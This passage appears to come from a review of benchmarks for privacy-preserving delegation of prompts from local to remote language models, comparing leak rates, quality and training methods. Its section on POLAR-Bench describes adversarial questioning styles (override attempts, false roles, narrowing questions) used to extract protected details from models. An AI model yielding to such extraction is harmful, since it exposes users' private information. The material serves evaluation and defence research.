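Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, had a much larger effect on quality. Comparing a fine-tuned system with a local model that had not been fine-tuned would exaggerate the benefit of delegation, so Ramírez and colleagues also fine-tuned the local models on the remote model's answers and tested them alone. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 51.2 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B scored 46.5 per cent. The fine-tuned delegation systems beat these stronger baselines by about 17 points, the best evidence on any of the three benchmarks that sending a rewritten prompt is worthwhile.

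The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter system also scored 1.4 points higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter one, but that difference is smaller than the 3-point standard deviation across its three training runs. The smaller system's lower leak rate, 6 per cent against 12, is more convincing. Someone with hardware for the larger model could also run it alone, with a quality rate of 60 per cent and no leakage.

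A verifier can keep a query on the local model, and the main results don't show how often it did. This makes the leak rates harder to interpret, because a system could lower its rate by rewriting queries better or by keeping more of them local.

In the version of the paper that appeared at ACL in July 2026, Ramírez and colleagues call the training procedure PROFIT and again conclude that small trained models match or exceed much larger untrained ones.

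### Which details leak most

The fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was worst at hiding details that people tend to mention in passing:

| Most leaked | Rate (%) | Least leaked | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 12 | Web link | 0 |
| Habits | 10 | Email address | 0 |
| Having children | 9 | Credit card | 0 |
| Health | 7 | Name | 2 |
| Gender | 6 | Phone number | 3 |

The obvious explanation is that a phone number is easy to delete, while a habit or a religion may affect the wording of the whole request. To test this, Ramírez and colleagues divided the details in English queries into those stated outright and those only implied. Most models did leak more of the implied details.

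Models may also ignore a user's instruction to withhold a detail when sharing it seems normal. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether each detail would be appropriate to share in its context, leaving aside the user's wishes. Most models leaked more of the protected details it considered appropriate than of those it considered inappropriate. Fine-tuning narrowed this gap, but it remained larger than the gap between stated and implied details. In the leave request, for example, a model might mention the surgery even though the user's profile forbids it, because people usually give a reason when they ask for leave.

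Fine-tuning also worked on queries newer than the training data. A version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned only on queries from before 2024 had a quality rate of 59.5 per cent on test queries from 2023 and 58.6 per cent on those from 2024.

### Results on DelegateCI-Bench

Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite queries and paired it with three local models that wrote the final answers. They compared it with PAPILLON, Presidio, and a method by Ngong and colleagues that uses instructions alone. GPT-4o was the remote model throughout. "Leak" in the table is the query-level leak rate, and "average" is the mean of general quality and medical accuracy.

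| System | General leak (%) | General quality (%) | Medical leak (%) | Medical accuracy (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unedited query | – | 100 | – | 79.5 | 89.8 |
| Presidio | 89.6 | 89.2 | 1.8 | 64.2 | 76.7 |
| **Qwen 2.5 1.5B** alone | 0 | 71.8 | 0 | 34.0 | 52.9 |
| with PAPILLON | 38.5 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 35.0 | 57.7 |
| with Ngong and colleagues' method | 19.8 | 80.0 | 16.7 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
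| with the trained rewriter | 8.0 | 89.5 | 4.2 | 41.2 | 65.4 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** alone | 0 | 89.9 | 0 | 47.3 | 68.6 |
| with PAPILLON | 6.9 | 93.5 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 76.3 |
| with Ngong and colleagues' method | 7.6 | 96.0 | 20.3 | 49.0 | 72.5 |
| with the trained rewriter | 8.0 | 95.3 | 4.2 | 62.0 | 78.7 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** alone | 0 | 87.2 | 0 | 60.7 | 74.0 |
| with PAPILLON | 3.0 | 92.2 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
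| with Ngong and colleagues' method | 5.1 | 92.7 | 28.5 | 62.8 | 77.8 |
| with the trained rewriter | 8.0 | 94.3 | 4.2 | 66.7 | 80.5 |

The trained rewriter had the best average score with each local model, beating the local-only baseline by about 13, 10 and 7 points. The weakest local model gained the most, probably because its own answers left the most for GPT-4o's reply to improve.

The rewriter's privacy advantage is less consistent. With the smallest local model, it leaked far less than the alternatives. On general queries with the two larger models, it did no better than PAPILLON or Ngong and colleagues' method, though those methods used larger models for rewriting. The rewriter had the advantage of training on other items from the same benchmark, including medical ones. PAPILLON's instructions came from the original system, which aims to remove PII rather than every detail a task doesn't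 need.

PAPILLON's general leak rate with Llama 3.1 8B, 3.0 per cent of queries, is doubtful because it is lower than the detail-level rate of 4.6 per cent. The two figures would be plausible if swapped, but the paper doesn't explain them, so this row shouldn't count as the lowest leakage in the table.

PAPILLON also scored below its local-only baseline on average, entirely because of the medical questions. Llama answered 60.7 per cent of them correctly alone but only 49.2 per cent with PAPILLON, although it had the original question both times. Lost information can't be the whole explanation, because PAPILLON's prompts kept 62 per cent of the needed medical facts, while those from Ngong and colleagues' method kept only 42 per cent and led to better answers. A likely reason is that GPT-4o gave a confident answer to a distorted question and Llama adopted it. Consulting a more capable remote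 model can therefore produce worse answers than using the local model alone.

On medical questions, Presidio leaked less than the trained rewriter and had higher accuracy than the rewriter did with either Qwen model. The private details in those questions seem unusually easy to remove, so the rewriter's medical results are weak evidence that training helps.

Some differences are also within sampling error. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,000 general and 600 medical items. If those sizes are right, the rewriter's six-point gain over Llama alone on medical questions is about 2.2 standard errors, and its lead over Ngong and colleagues' method is about 1.4 standard errors. The 15-point gain over Qwen 2.5 7B alone is much too large to be due to chance.

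### Tuning instructions with benchmark scores

The labels researchers use to score a system can also help improve it. The simplest way is to change the system's instructions and keep the versions that score best. Li and colleagues did this with an optimiser called MIPRO v2, which uses a model to propose new wordings of the instructions for both of PAPILLON's steps. It tried 200 combinations on small batches from 150 training queries, with another 150 queries for validation. For Llama 3.1 8B, quality rose by 13.7 points and leakage fell by 9.9 points.

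Tuning can worsen anything that the tuning score leaves out. The score in the 2026 runs by Li, Yu and Hirschberg left out leakage. With Llama 3.1 8B, the quality rate rose from 74.7 to 82.8 per cent, but leakage rose by 11 points. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, quality rose by 17 points and leakage by 9 points.

Most newer PUPA results come from papers about prompt optimisers, which use the dataset as one of several test tasks. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a record of each attempt, with its quality and leak scores, and writes better instructions. The program keeps any version that does best on at least one query, so that it doesn't commit too early to a single approach. *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, September 2026) adds a way to find which step caused a failure, by giving one step at a time a hint based on the correct answer and checking whether the result improves.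 On PUPA, a hint to a single step fixed 28 of 31 failures. The table shows combined privacy and quality scores, from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Model | Before tuning | GEPA | AgentGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 80.8 | 91.9 | – |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 78.6 | 94.5 | – |
| Chu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 80.9 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| Chu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 84.7 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

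The Qwen3 8B results agree closely, so GEPA's improvement appears reproducible. AgentGrad's lead is negligible with that model and about two standard errors across three runs with GPT-5-mini. Instructions tuned on one part of PUPA also worked on the 237 comparison queries, where AgentGrad raised GPT-5-mini's score from 88.4 to 94.4.

Scores depend heavily on which models are used. *ROMA* (2026), a paper on coordinating several AI agents, reports 85.6 for GEPA with GPT-4.1 mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, nine points below what Agrawal and colleagues obtained with GPT-4.1 mini. A modified optimiser, GEPA+, reached 91.7.

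It would be a mistake to read these scores as proof that delegation now works well. If the combined score is the plain average of quality and 1 − leak, the 2024 results for PAPILLON convert as follows:

| System in 2024 | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | (81.5 + 100) / 2 | 90.8 |
| PAPILLON, after tuning | (85.5 + 92.5) / 2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, redacted query | (77.2 + 100) / 2 | 88.6 |

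The local model alone scores higher because it leaks nothing. A model working alone would need a quality rate of only about 84 per cent to match GEPA's 91.9, and Qwen3 8B might well achieve that. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues include a local-only baseline in their main results.

In Mitra and Mahmud's runs with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model also served as the trusted local model, so, as they acknowledge, an outside company received every query in full. The runs show how well a model can rewrite queries, but copying this setup wouldn't protect a user's information. None of the runs used a model released in 2026, so it is unclear how much today's models would leak.

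### Training on filtered examples

For PEEP, Ramírez and colleagues ran their whole system on the training queries and used the results to make examples for each step:

- **Rewriting:** they kept a rewritten prompt if the final answer was at least as good as the remote model's and less than 30 per cent of the protected details had leaked. They also used original queries that contained nothing protected, to teach the model to leave those alone.
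- **Checking:** the correct output was "no" if the rewritten prompt leaked any protected detail and "yes" otherwise.
- **Writing the final answer:** the model learned to produce the delegation system's answer if it was at least as good as the remote model's. If not, the target was the local model's own answer, provided that it met the same standard, and otherwise the remote model's.

The 30 per cent limit means some rewriting examples contain leaks. If a query has four protected details, a prompt that reveals one still qualifies. The researchers chose the limit because accepting only perfect prompts would have removed the more complex queries and left only easy ones for training. The checking step allows no leaks, so it can catch some that the rewriting step learned to let through.

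The fine-tuned systems also made fewer compound errors. Before training, the local model sometimes distorted the query and then made the mistake worse when it merged the reply.

### A reward for keeping needed details

DelegateCI-Bench lists both the details a task needs and those it doesn't, which allowed Huang and colleagues to score any rewritten prompt without waiting for an answer. Their reward *R* has two cases:

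R = −1, if the prompt is empty or any unneeded detail leaks

R = ρ^α × min(1, e^(1 − L/L\*)), otherwise

Here ρ is the share of needed details that the prompt keeps, and α is a number between 0 and 1. *L* is the prompt's length, and *L\** is the length of a reference rewrite that a more advanced model wrote in advance. The reward falls quickly if the prompt is longer than *L\**, but there is no penalty for being shorter.

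Suppose the leave request has two needed details, "four weeks" and "3 March". With α set to 0.5 for illustration, the rewards would be:

| Rewritten prompt | ρ | L/L\* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has both details and no leak | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Omits the start date | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Has both details but is twice as long as the target | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Has both details and mentions Eva | 1 | 1 | −1.00 |

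The length penalty stops the rewriter from padding its prompts with anything that might count as a needed detail. The exponent α gives the first needed details the most weight, which gives the rewriter a clear signal early in training. With four needed details and the same α, keeping the first one adds 0.50 to the reward, but keeping the last one adds only 0.13. Any leak lowers the reward by far more than that, so leaving a detail out is safer when it isn't clear whether it is needed. This may explain why the trained rewriter still omitted 40 per cent of the needed details in general queries and 29 per cent in medical ones.

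For each training query, the model writes eight prompts. The training method, GRPO, compares each prompt's reward with the average of the eight and makes the better prompts more likely. If all eight leak, they all score −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

To see what each part of the reward did, Huang and colleagues trained the rewriter again with one part missing:

| Reward | General queries with a leak (%) | Needed medical facts kept (%) |
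|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.0 | 71.0 |
| Without the privacy term | 49.7 | 83.0 |
| Without the term for needed details | 3.3 | 29.9 |

Without the privacy term, the rewriter mostly copied the query. When the term for needed details was removed instead, it wrote almost empty prompts because nothing rewarded it for including more. Both results are expected from the formula, and they show that training on leakage alone would produce a system that scores very well on privacy but isn't very useful.

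All three projects scored the finished system with the same measure that guided its training or tuning. Some of the reported gains may therefore reflect quirks of a judge model or an automatic test. The trained rewriter's leak rate, for example, was much higher under a separate judge.

### Personal details that the rewriter invents

Rewriting a prompt can also add invented sensitive details. Huang and colleagues found them in 6.6 per cent of the trained rewriter's prompts and 9.2 per cent of PAPILLON's. PAPILLON doesn't train the model, so the training reward can't be the only cause.

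In one example, a medical question describes a young child who suddenly turned pale and stopped running. The rewritten prompt adds a pet Chihuahua, which the child is playing with, and a reference to a heart tracing "on the next page". That reference reads like part of an exam paper, so the rewriter may have reproduced a similar question from its training data.

Inventing a dog's breed is harmless, but inventing an illness or relative could change the remote model's answer. Such additions affect the quality rate only if the final answer gets noticeably worse, and the local model may remove them when it writes that answer. Li and colleagues also found that PAPILLON often added material to a request, some of which contradicted the original query. A simple safeguard would be to compare the people, places and conditions in the rewritten prompt with those in the query, and have the local model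 try again if anything new appears.

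## Tests with a probing third party, several turns or stored personal data

PUPA and PEEP test one rewritten prompt at a time, so they don't cover follow-up questions from the remote model. After receiving the rewritten leave request, the model might ask what kind of surgery the writer is having or who will cover her work. Each answer could reveal more private details, which accumulate over the conversation. An assistant may also fetch private information that the user never typed, such as a hospital letter in her email.

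Newer benchmarks cover these situations, but many of them measure leaks to recipients such as a colleague, a hotel or another organisation's software, rather than to a model provider.

### Details that build up over several messages

Software for building assistants often resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) gives the example of a banking customer who mentions their name, city, employer and income in four separate messages. With the fourth message, the provider receives all four details together.

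CAMP is a program that tracks this build-up. It gives each type of detail a weight *w*, and raises the weight according to *d*, the number of other types already in the conversation:

Exposure = sum of w × (1 + α × d)

Suppose α is 0.1 and the facts in the leave request arrive one at a time:

| New detail | Weight | Exposure so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Ruiz | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Halden Freight | 0.30 | 0.99 |
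| Tulsa | 0.50 | 1.68 |
| Endometriosis | 0.85 | 2.93 |

When the score reaches a threshold, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the history with invented ones and restores the originals in the model's reply. With a threshold of 2.0, one of three that Panjwani tried, this would happen only when the user mentions the diagnosis. By then the provider would already have the other three details and could compare the original and altered versions of the conversation. Panjwani tested the program on only four invented conversations, so the score is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence of protection.

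*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a delegation test that uses de-identified records of real emergency-department visits. A local model handles each visit and can consult three remote specialists, so any leak goes to them. The specialists are copies of GPT-5.6 Luna with different instructions, and each may ask for one more fact before answering, such as the patient's employer or household.

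The researchers added invented personal details to each record, including a job, an address and a next of kin, and counted how often these leaked. They also had a model extract identifying facts from the outgoing messages, then counted how many of the 205,504 patients in the full set of records matched those facts. In the table, "instructions only" means an untrained local model told to protect privacy.

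| Local model | System | Visits that leaked a personal detail (%) | Visits that matched ten or fewer patients (%) | Patients narrowed to ten or fewer by linking visits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Instructions only | 94.3 | 48 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 12B | PAPILLON | 21.2 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | PrivMeSA | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | Instructions only | 98.0 | 74 | 99 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | PAPILLON | 79.9 | 42 | 91 |
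| Granite 4.2 8B | PrivMeSA | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PAPILLON rewrites each message separately. With Gemma, its messages from a single visit rarely identified anyone, but linking a patient's visits narrowed 8 per cent of patients to a group of ten or fewer. Some of that increase would occur without linking, because patients made about 4.5 visits each, and a 1 per cent risk per visit would expose about 4 per cent of them. The effect of linking is clearer in the medians. The facts from the median visit matched 7,265 patients, while those from all of the median patient's visits matched 1,183. An ordinary provider wouldn't have the hospital's records to search, so the figures are better for comparing systems than for estimating real risk.

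PrivMeSA, the researchers' own system, learned in training when to refuse the specialists' questions. A version trained with specialists who never asked for personal information leaked a detail in 81 per cent of visits when specialists did ask. A rewriter that does well on single prompts could fail in the same way. PrivMeSA with Gemma averaged 59 per cent accuracy on three clinical tasks, three points higher than Gemma trained to work alone and almost seven points higher than PAPILLON.

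Vague wording may protect personal information especially poorly when the recipient asks questions. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had seven models write messages for users who wanted to hide something, for example from a supervisor. A simulated recipient asked two ordinary follow-up questions, and another model then tried to guess the hidden facts. The follow-ups raised the share of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points when the first message used a more general phrase, 8.3 points when it left the fact out, and 3.9 points when it gave a plausible false reason.

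Leaving the fact out still leaked the least overall with all seven models. The leaks in this test reach the message's recipient, so giving a false reason would also mean lying to them. In the leave request, the results suggest that "gynaecological surgery" might prompt Dana Ruiz to ask a question that plain "surgery" would not.

### POLAR-Bench: a third party that asks for too much

*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can share only what a task needs when a third party asks for more. A trusted model reads a private document, a task and a privacy policy, then talks to a model that represents an outside organisation. For example, a clinic's booking system needs the type of appointment and the times the patient is free, but not the insurance number. Leaks go to the third party's system rather than to a model provider. Like the local model in delegation, the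 trusted model has all the information and selects what to pass on.

The benchmark has 7,852 synthetic samples in ten domains: medicine, recruitment, finance, education, customer support, law, insurance, housing, travel and cybersecurity. A typical sample has about six protected details, four needed ones and a few irrelevant ones. A program chose and labelled the details before a language model wrote the document. The task instructions contain no hints about privacy, so the trusted model has to use the policy alone to work out what to withhold.

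There are five types of policy:

- **Named fields:** the policy lists what to withhold, such as a phone number.
- **Categories:** it protects a general kind of information, such as contact details.
- **Conditions:** it allows disclosure only in some circumstances, such as when a clinician asks about medication.
- **Less precise versions:** it allows, for example, the country but not the city.
- **Conflicts:** it forbids something that would help with the task, such as the fact that makes one job candidate the best choice.

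The third party also has five styles of questioning. It may make one direct request, narrow down the answer through a series of questions, claim a role that seems to justify access, try to override the policy, or become more intrusive over three to six turns. Combining the policies and styles gives a five-by-five grid. Llama 3.3 70B played the third party in the main tests.

### Scoring by matching values

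Because every detail has a label from the start, a program can score the conversation without a judge model. It looks for the listed values in the trusted model's replies, allowing for differences in punctuation, spacing and date or amount formats. It then checks which of the revealed details belong to the protected set and which to the needed set.

Privacy = 1 − (protected details revealed) / (all protected details)

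Utility = (needed details revealed) / (all needed details)

In one published conversation, the trusted model revealed all six protected details and two of the three needed ones, so it scored 0 for privacy and 0.67 for utility. In one reply, it refused to share the patient's contact details but included the email address and phone number.

The program matches text, so it can miss reworded leaks, as Zheng, Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It failed to find "requires manual review" in a document that had "requiring manual review". It would also miss a plain "yes" to a question that contained the protected fact. Narrowing questions invite such answers, so the true leak rate for that style may be higher than the measured rate.

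### Results by model and position in the grid

The table shows some of the 22 models tested. The privacy column gives the percentage of protected details withheld, and the utility column gives the percentage of needed details shared.

| Trusted model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 85.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4 | 71.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 99.3 | 89.9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 98.9 | 61.2 |
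| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73.0 | 87.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 65.7 | 71.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 57.8 | 82.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 48.3 | 82.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.3 | 78.1 |

The best models withheld over 99 per cent of the protected details. Each conversation had about six such details, so GLM-5.1's leaks could still have affected up to 4.5 per cent of conversations. Some other models scored high on privacy because they said too little. GLM-4.7 Flash, for example, withheld nearly 40 per cent of what the third party needed.

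Most of the small models that people might run locally did much worse. Gemma 4 E4B was an exception and scored higher than the far larger Apertus 70B on both measures, so size alone isn't a reliable guide to choosing a local model. Models that did well on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, also tended to have better privacy scores (correlation 0.75), but not better utility scores.

A few published figures conflict. SmolLM3 3B has a privacy score of 46.3 in one table and 39.9 in another, while Qwen3 32B has scores of 77.3 and 53.4. Qwen3 32B's place in the ranking is therefore uncertain.

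Averaged over all the models, the style of questioning mattered much more than the type of policy:

| Questioning style | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 89.7 | 75.6 |
| Attempt to override the policy | 87.3 | 75.5 |
| Claimed role | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Gradual, over several turns | 78.1 | 84.2 |
| Narrowing questions | 66.1 | 76.9 |

| Policy type | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
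| Conditions | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| Named fields | 81.7 | 79.1 |
| Conflicts | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Categories | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Less precise versions | 78.7 | 78.3 |

Zheng, Gao and colleagues found no significant interaction between the type of request and the type of policy, so their effects roughly add up. On that basis, average privacy would range from about 64 for narrowing questions under a policy that allows less precise versions to about 91 for a direct request under a conditional policy. The researchers had expected conflicting policies to be the hardest, but these were near the middle.

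Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The strongest ones scored about the same whatever the style, while Apertus 70B's privacy score fell to 29.7 under narrowing questions. A test that used only direct requests would miss most of this weakness. Average privacy scores also varied by subject, from a low of 73 in recruitment to a high of 88 in housing.

Adding PrivacyChecker, an existing tool that examines where information is going and whether it should go there, raised Ministral 3 3B's privacy score from 48 to 76 and lowered its utility by less than three points. The gains for Apertus 70B and SmolLM3 3B were smaller, at 6 and 10 points.

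### Secrets that an assistant retrieves

In *PrivacyBench*, the assistant searches the user's messages, blog posts, purchases and past AI chats before each reply, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The benchmark has 48 invented users, whose records contain secrets they have shared with only some people. A model playing another person talks to the assistant for up to ten rounds. The assistant leaks a secret if it tells someone who isn't supposed to know, for example by telling a manager about a planned resignation.

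The highest leak rate was 26.56 per cent of conversations, for Gemini 2.5 Flash under direct questioning. An instruction to protect secrets cut that rate to 10.09 per cent, but Kimi K2's rate under direct questioning rose from 14.6 to 18.1 per cent with the instruction. Averaged over five models and both direct and indirect questioning, the rate fell from 15.80 per cent without the instruction to the often-quoted 5.12 per cent with it. None of these rates includes hints.

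With or without the instruction, the search fetched a document containing a secret in about 62 per cent of turns with someone who wasn't supposed to know it. The search matches text by meaning, regardless of who is asking, so a question about future plans can bring up a private chat about resigning.

When a system delegates the reply to a remote model, this retrieval rate may matter more than the leak rate, because the remote model has to receive the retrieved documents to write the reply. The 62 per cent comes from conversations aimed at secrets, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use, but filtering only the user's typed message would still leave the retrieved documents exposed.

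Storing information for later can create a similar problem. *PiSAs* (2026) tests systems whose agents work for several users. Giving the agents a memory reduced inappropriate disclosures in their messages to each other, but total visibility violations rose from 15–28 per cent to 36–50 per cent because private information had moved into the memory.

### Hints in messages written from memory

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures the hints about a user's private life, rather than stated secrets, that an assistant adds to its replies by itself. Some other tests ask software to find planted clues. In *InferPriv*, the assistant has a memory of everyday facts about a user, plus three records that point to a health condition, a religion or a financial state. It answers a routine request, such as a question about hotel arrangements, and another model tries to infer private facts about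 the user from the reply. The recipients are people such as travel coordinators and colleagues, who don't try to extract private information.

The benchmark has 950 combinations of user, sensitive fact and task. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the same fact when the memory didn't contain the sensitive records. They also excluded tasks that required the assistant to act on those records. The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the fact or let the guesser identify it on the first try, with and without an instruction not to overshare.

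| Model | Named the fact (%) | Let the guesser identify it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 → 0.0 | 35.8 → 21.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 → 0.9 | 23.5 → 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 → 0.0 | 16.6 → 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 → 2.9 | 53.7 → 23.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 → 14.7 | 59.7 → 33.4 |

The instruction almost eliminated direct statements for most of the models, but many hints remained. Some of these hints were close to direct statements. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol asked a hotel coordinator for a refrigerator to store insulin, and the guesser's first answer was diabetes. This counted as a hint because "insulin" isn't on the list of words that count as naming diabetes. Requests for kosher or halal food also counted as hints. A broader list would narrow the gap between the two columns. Because one revealing reply in five is enough to count, the rate for a single reply would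 be lower than the reported rate.

Removing the name of the condition from the stored records made almost no difference. With the privacy instruction, the guesser identified the fact from GPT-6.1 Sol's replies 20.6 per cent of the time when the records didn't name it and 21.0 per cent when most of them did. Huang, Fu and colleagues suggest withholding records that a task doesn't need before the assistant starts writing, although they haven't tested this. If the user wanted a refrigerator, the assistant could still ask whether the room has one without explaining why.

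## Choosing a benchmark for a given use and reading a reported score

Anyone choosing a system to protect prompts has to work out which of the many available tests resembles their intended use. In October 2026, Ganesh and colleagues argued that no single way of protecting prompts suits every use, and that researchers should evaluate each method in the context where people will use it.

### The argument against one method for every use

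Ganesh and colleagues began with four surveys of privacy in language models, which covered 228 papers. Of these, 31 dealt with the privacy of the prompt itself. By the researchers' count, 25 of the 31 were meant for any use of a language model rather than a particular application, and 18 didn't discuss where their method might fail. The researchers also found 11 public tools for protecting prompts, none of them built for a specialised context such as medicine or law.

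The evidence from the tools is weaker than it looks. Five of them, including Ollama and llama.cpp, run a model on the user's own machine and send nothing to a provider, so they have little need to distinguish one context from another. A web search for privacy tools would also miss systems that companies build for themselves. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's system that filters prompts only for uses where the company's data classification requires it. The 31 papers also don't include those that introduced the four main delegation datasets.

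The second part of the argument is that the aims of a universal method conflict. It would need to protect well, preserve the quality of answers, run efficiently, adapt to different fields and be easy to use. Redaction takes little computation and is easy to understand, but a reader can often infer what is missing. Adding random noise gives a mathematical guarantee but damages the wording. If the noise replaces one drug with a similar one, the answer may be wrong and the prompt still reveals something about the illness. Some forms of encryption let a model process text without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for large models. Methods that adapt to the norms of each situation require users to understand those norms.

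That last conflict may not be permanent. A privacy profile in PEEP can be as simple as "don't share anything about my health", which takes no special knowledge to write, although the systems tested so far don't follow such profiles reliably. But researchers would need separate evaluations even if a universal method existed, because they would have to test it in many contexts to find out that it was universal.

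Ganesh and colleagues consider the objection that people who need a different tool for every task may end up using none, so an imperfect general tool is better than nothing. They accept that a general baseline can be useful, but reply that a false sense of security may lead people to share more than they otherwise would. They don't measure how often this happens. Another objection is that the field is young and will specialise as it matures. They reply that companies already sell "one-stop" privacy products, so users can't wait for the field to specialise.

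The most important objection for benchmarks is that a model could learn the context. Ganesh and colleagues answer it only briefly, citing earlier arguments that software can't settle social norms by itself. But the rewriters trained on PEEP and DelegateCI-Bench learned to treat the same kind of detail differently from one query to the next. The context-specific tests that Ganesh and colleagues want could show whether the rewriters would also do this on queries unlike their training data.

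They also recommend teaching users more about privacy, which may be hard. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 people in the United States judged what a model could infer from short texts, and they did only slightly better than chance.

### Matching three users to a dataset

Ganesh and colleagues illustrate their argument with three invented users. They don't match them to datasets, but the closest ones are probably these:

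| User | What needs protection | From whom | Closest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runner planning a marathon | Habits, health and interests | The provider, and advertisers who obtain the chat history | PEEP |
| An employee working with confidential documents | Business plans, figures and client information | The provider, but not the employer's own servers | PUPA |
| A non-native English speaker polishing emails | Identifying details of the writer and other people | The provider | PEEP |

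The runner wants a diet, exercises and a six-month training plan. PEEP has labels for hobbies, habits and health, and its profiles can mark any of them as forbidden, but such details are hard to hide. In Ramírez and colleagues' introductory example of their system, the user forbids any mention of liking the outdoors. The rewritten prompt, which the paper labels "privacy compliant", still says the writer enjoys "spending time outdoors".

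PEEP's leak rate also doesn't measure the risk of targeted advertising. An advertiser who sees a request for a marathon plan can offer running shoes, even if the prompt contains nothing else about the runner. Over six months, questions about meals, weight and a sore knee would reveal much more, but PEEP contains only single messages. A better test would have a model build an advertising profile from a user's whole series of prompts. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which an app sends volunteers' phone data to language models to infer what an online service would want to know about them.

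The runner only needs a quick first draft and intends to check the advice. A local model working alone might be good enough.

PUPA's queries seem a reasonable match for an employee who uses a company assistant to summarise reports and prepare presentations, because more than three-quarters of its comparison queries concern financial and corporate matters or quote emails and messages. But its labels mostly cover names, companies and places, so a system could send the provider unpublished sales figures or a plan to buy a competitor and still get a perfect privacy score.

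*RedacBench* (2026) has more suitable rules. It tests redaction under written policies that protect, for example, negotiation terms and clients' financial information. But some of the policies are very broad. One makes all strategic, financial, operational and legal information confidential, which would leave little of a typical company report to summarise.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an employee's daily work. In its 125 synthetic cases, an assistant must search emails, chats and meeting notes, then write to a manager, colleague or outside partner. Each case normally has four items the message needs and four the recipient shouldn't see. DeepSeek-R1 revealed something sensitive in the fewest cases, 16 per cent, but passed on only 53 per cent of the needed items. GPT-5 passed on 93 per cent and revealed something sensitive in 28 per cent of cases.

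These scores cover only the message to the recipient. CI-Work doesn't count the documents that an outside company's model receives while writing it.

An employer would also need to know how often protection interferes with ordinary work. The payments company's gateway can block a request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the reply. PUPA can't measure how often the gateway would block or alter harmless documents, because all its queries contain PII. The most useful test set would probably be a few hundred of the company's own documents, labelled under its policy and kept on its servers.

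**The email writer** cares more about accuracy and speed than about privacy, but wants to avoid sending unnecessary identifying details. PEEP is a good match because it is multilingual and mostly involves writing messages, though only 8 per cent of its tasks are text editing.

Ganesh and colleagues suggest that redaction may suit this user, though they say its limits in email writing are poorly understood. The PEEP results give some reason to doubt this suggestion, because about half of the answers produced with Presidio were worse than GPT-4o's own.

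Rewriting tasks have a different problem, because the remote model can't correct sentences it doesn't receive. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user wanted a paraphrase of a short text message. PAPILLON sent the remote model a request to paraphrase "the message about a customer's attire and a suit for sale", but didn't include the message. For polishing an email, replacing the names and leaving the other words alone would probably work better.

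PEEP's quality rate doesn't directly measure whether an edited email keeps the writer's meaning, and its main results don't include response times. The system by Ramírez and colleagues can call a model four times for one query, and they name the number of calls as a main limitation. Someone who wants a corrected email in two seconds might turn off protection that takes longer.

### Seven questions to ask about a leak rate

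1. What counts as a protected detail? The same rewrite of the leave request scored anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent under different rules, and the name of a dataset doesn't settle which rule applies. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses PEEP to test whether a model repeats private information in its reasoning or its answer. *Profile-DP* uses PEEP to count the withheld attributes that a released user profile reveals. Neither result is comparable with the leak rates that Ramírez and colleagues report for rewritten prompts.

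2. Is it a share of details or a share of queries? In CI-Work, GPT-5 leaked 11 per cent of the sensitive items, but at least one item leaked in 28 per cent of cases. A reader who took the first figure for the second would miss more than half of the affected cases.

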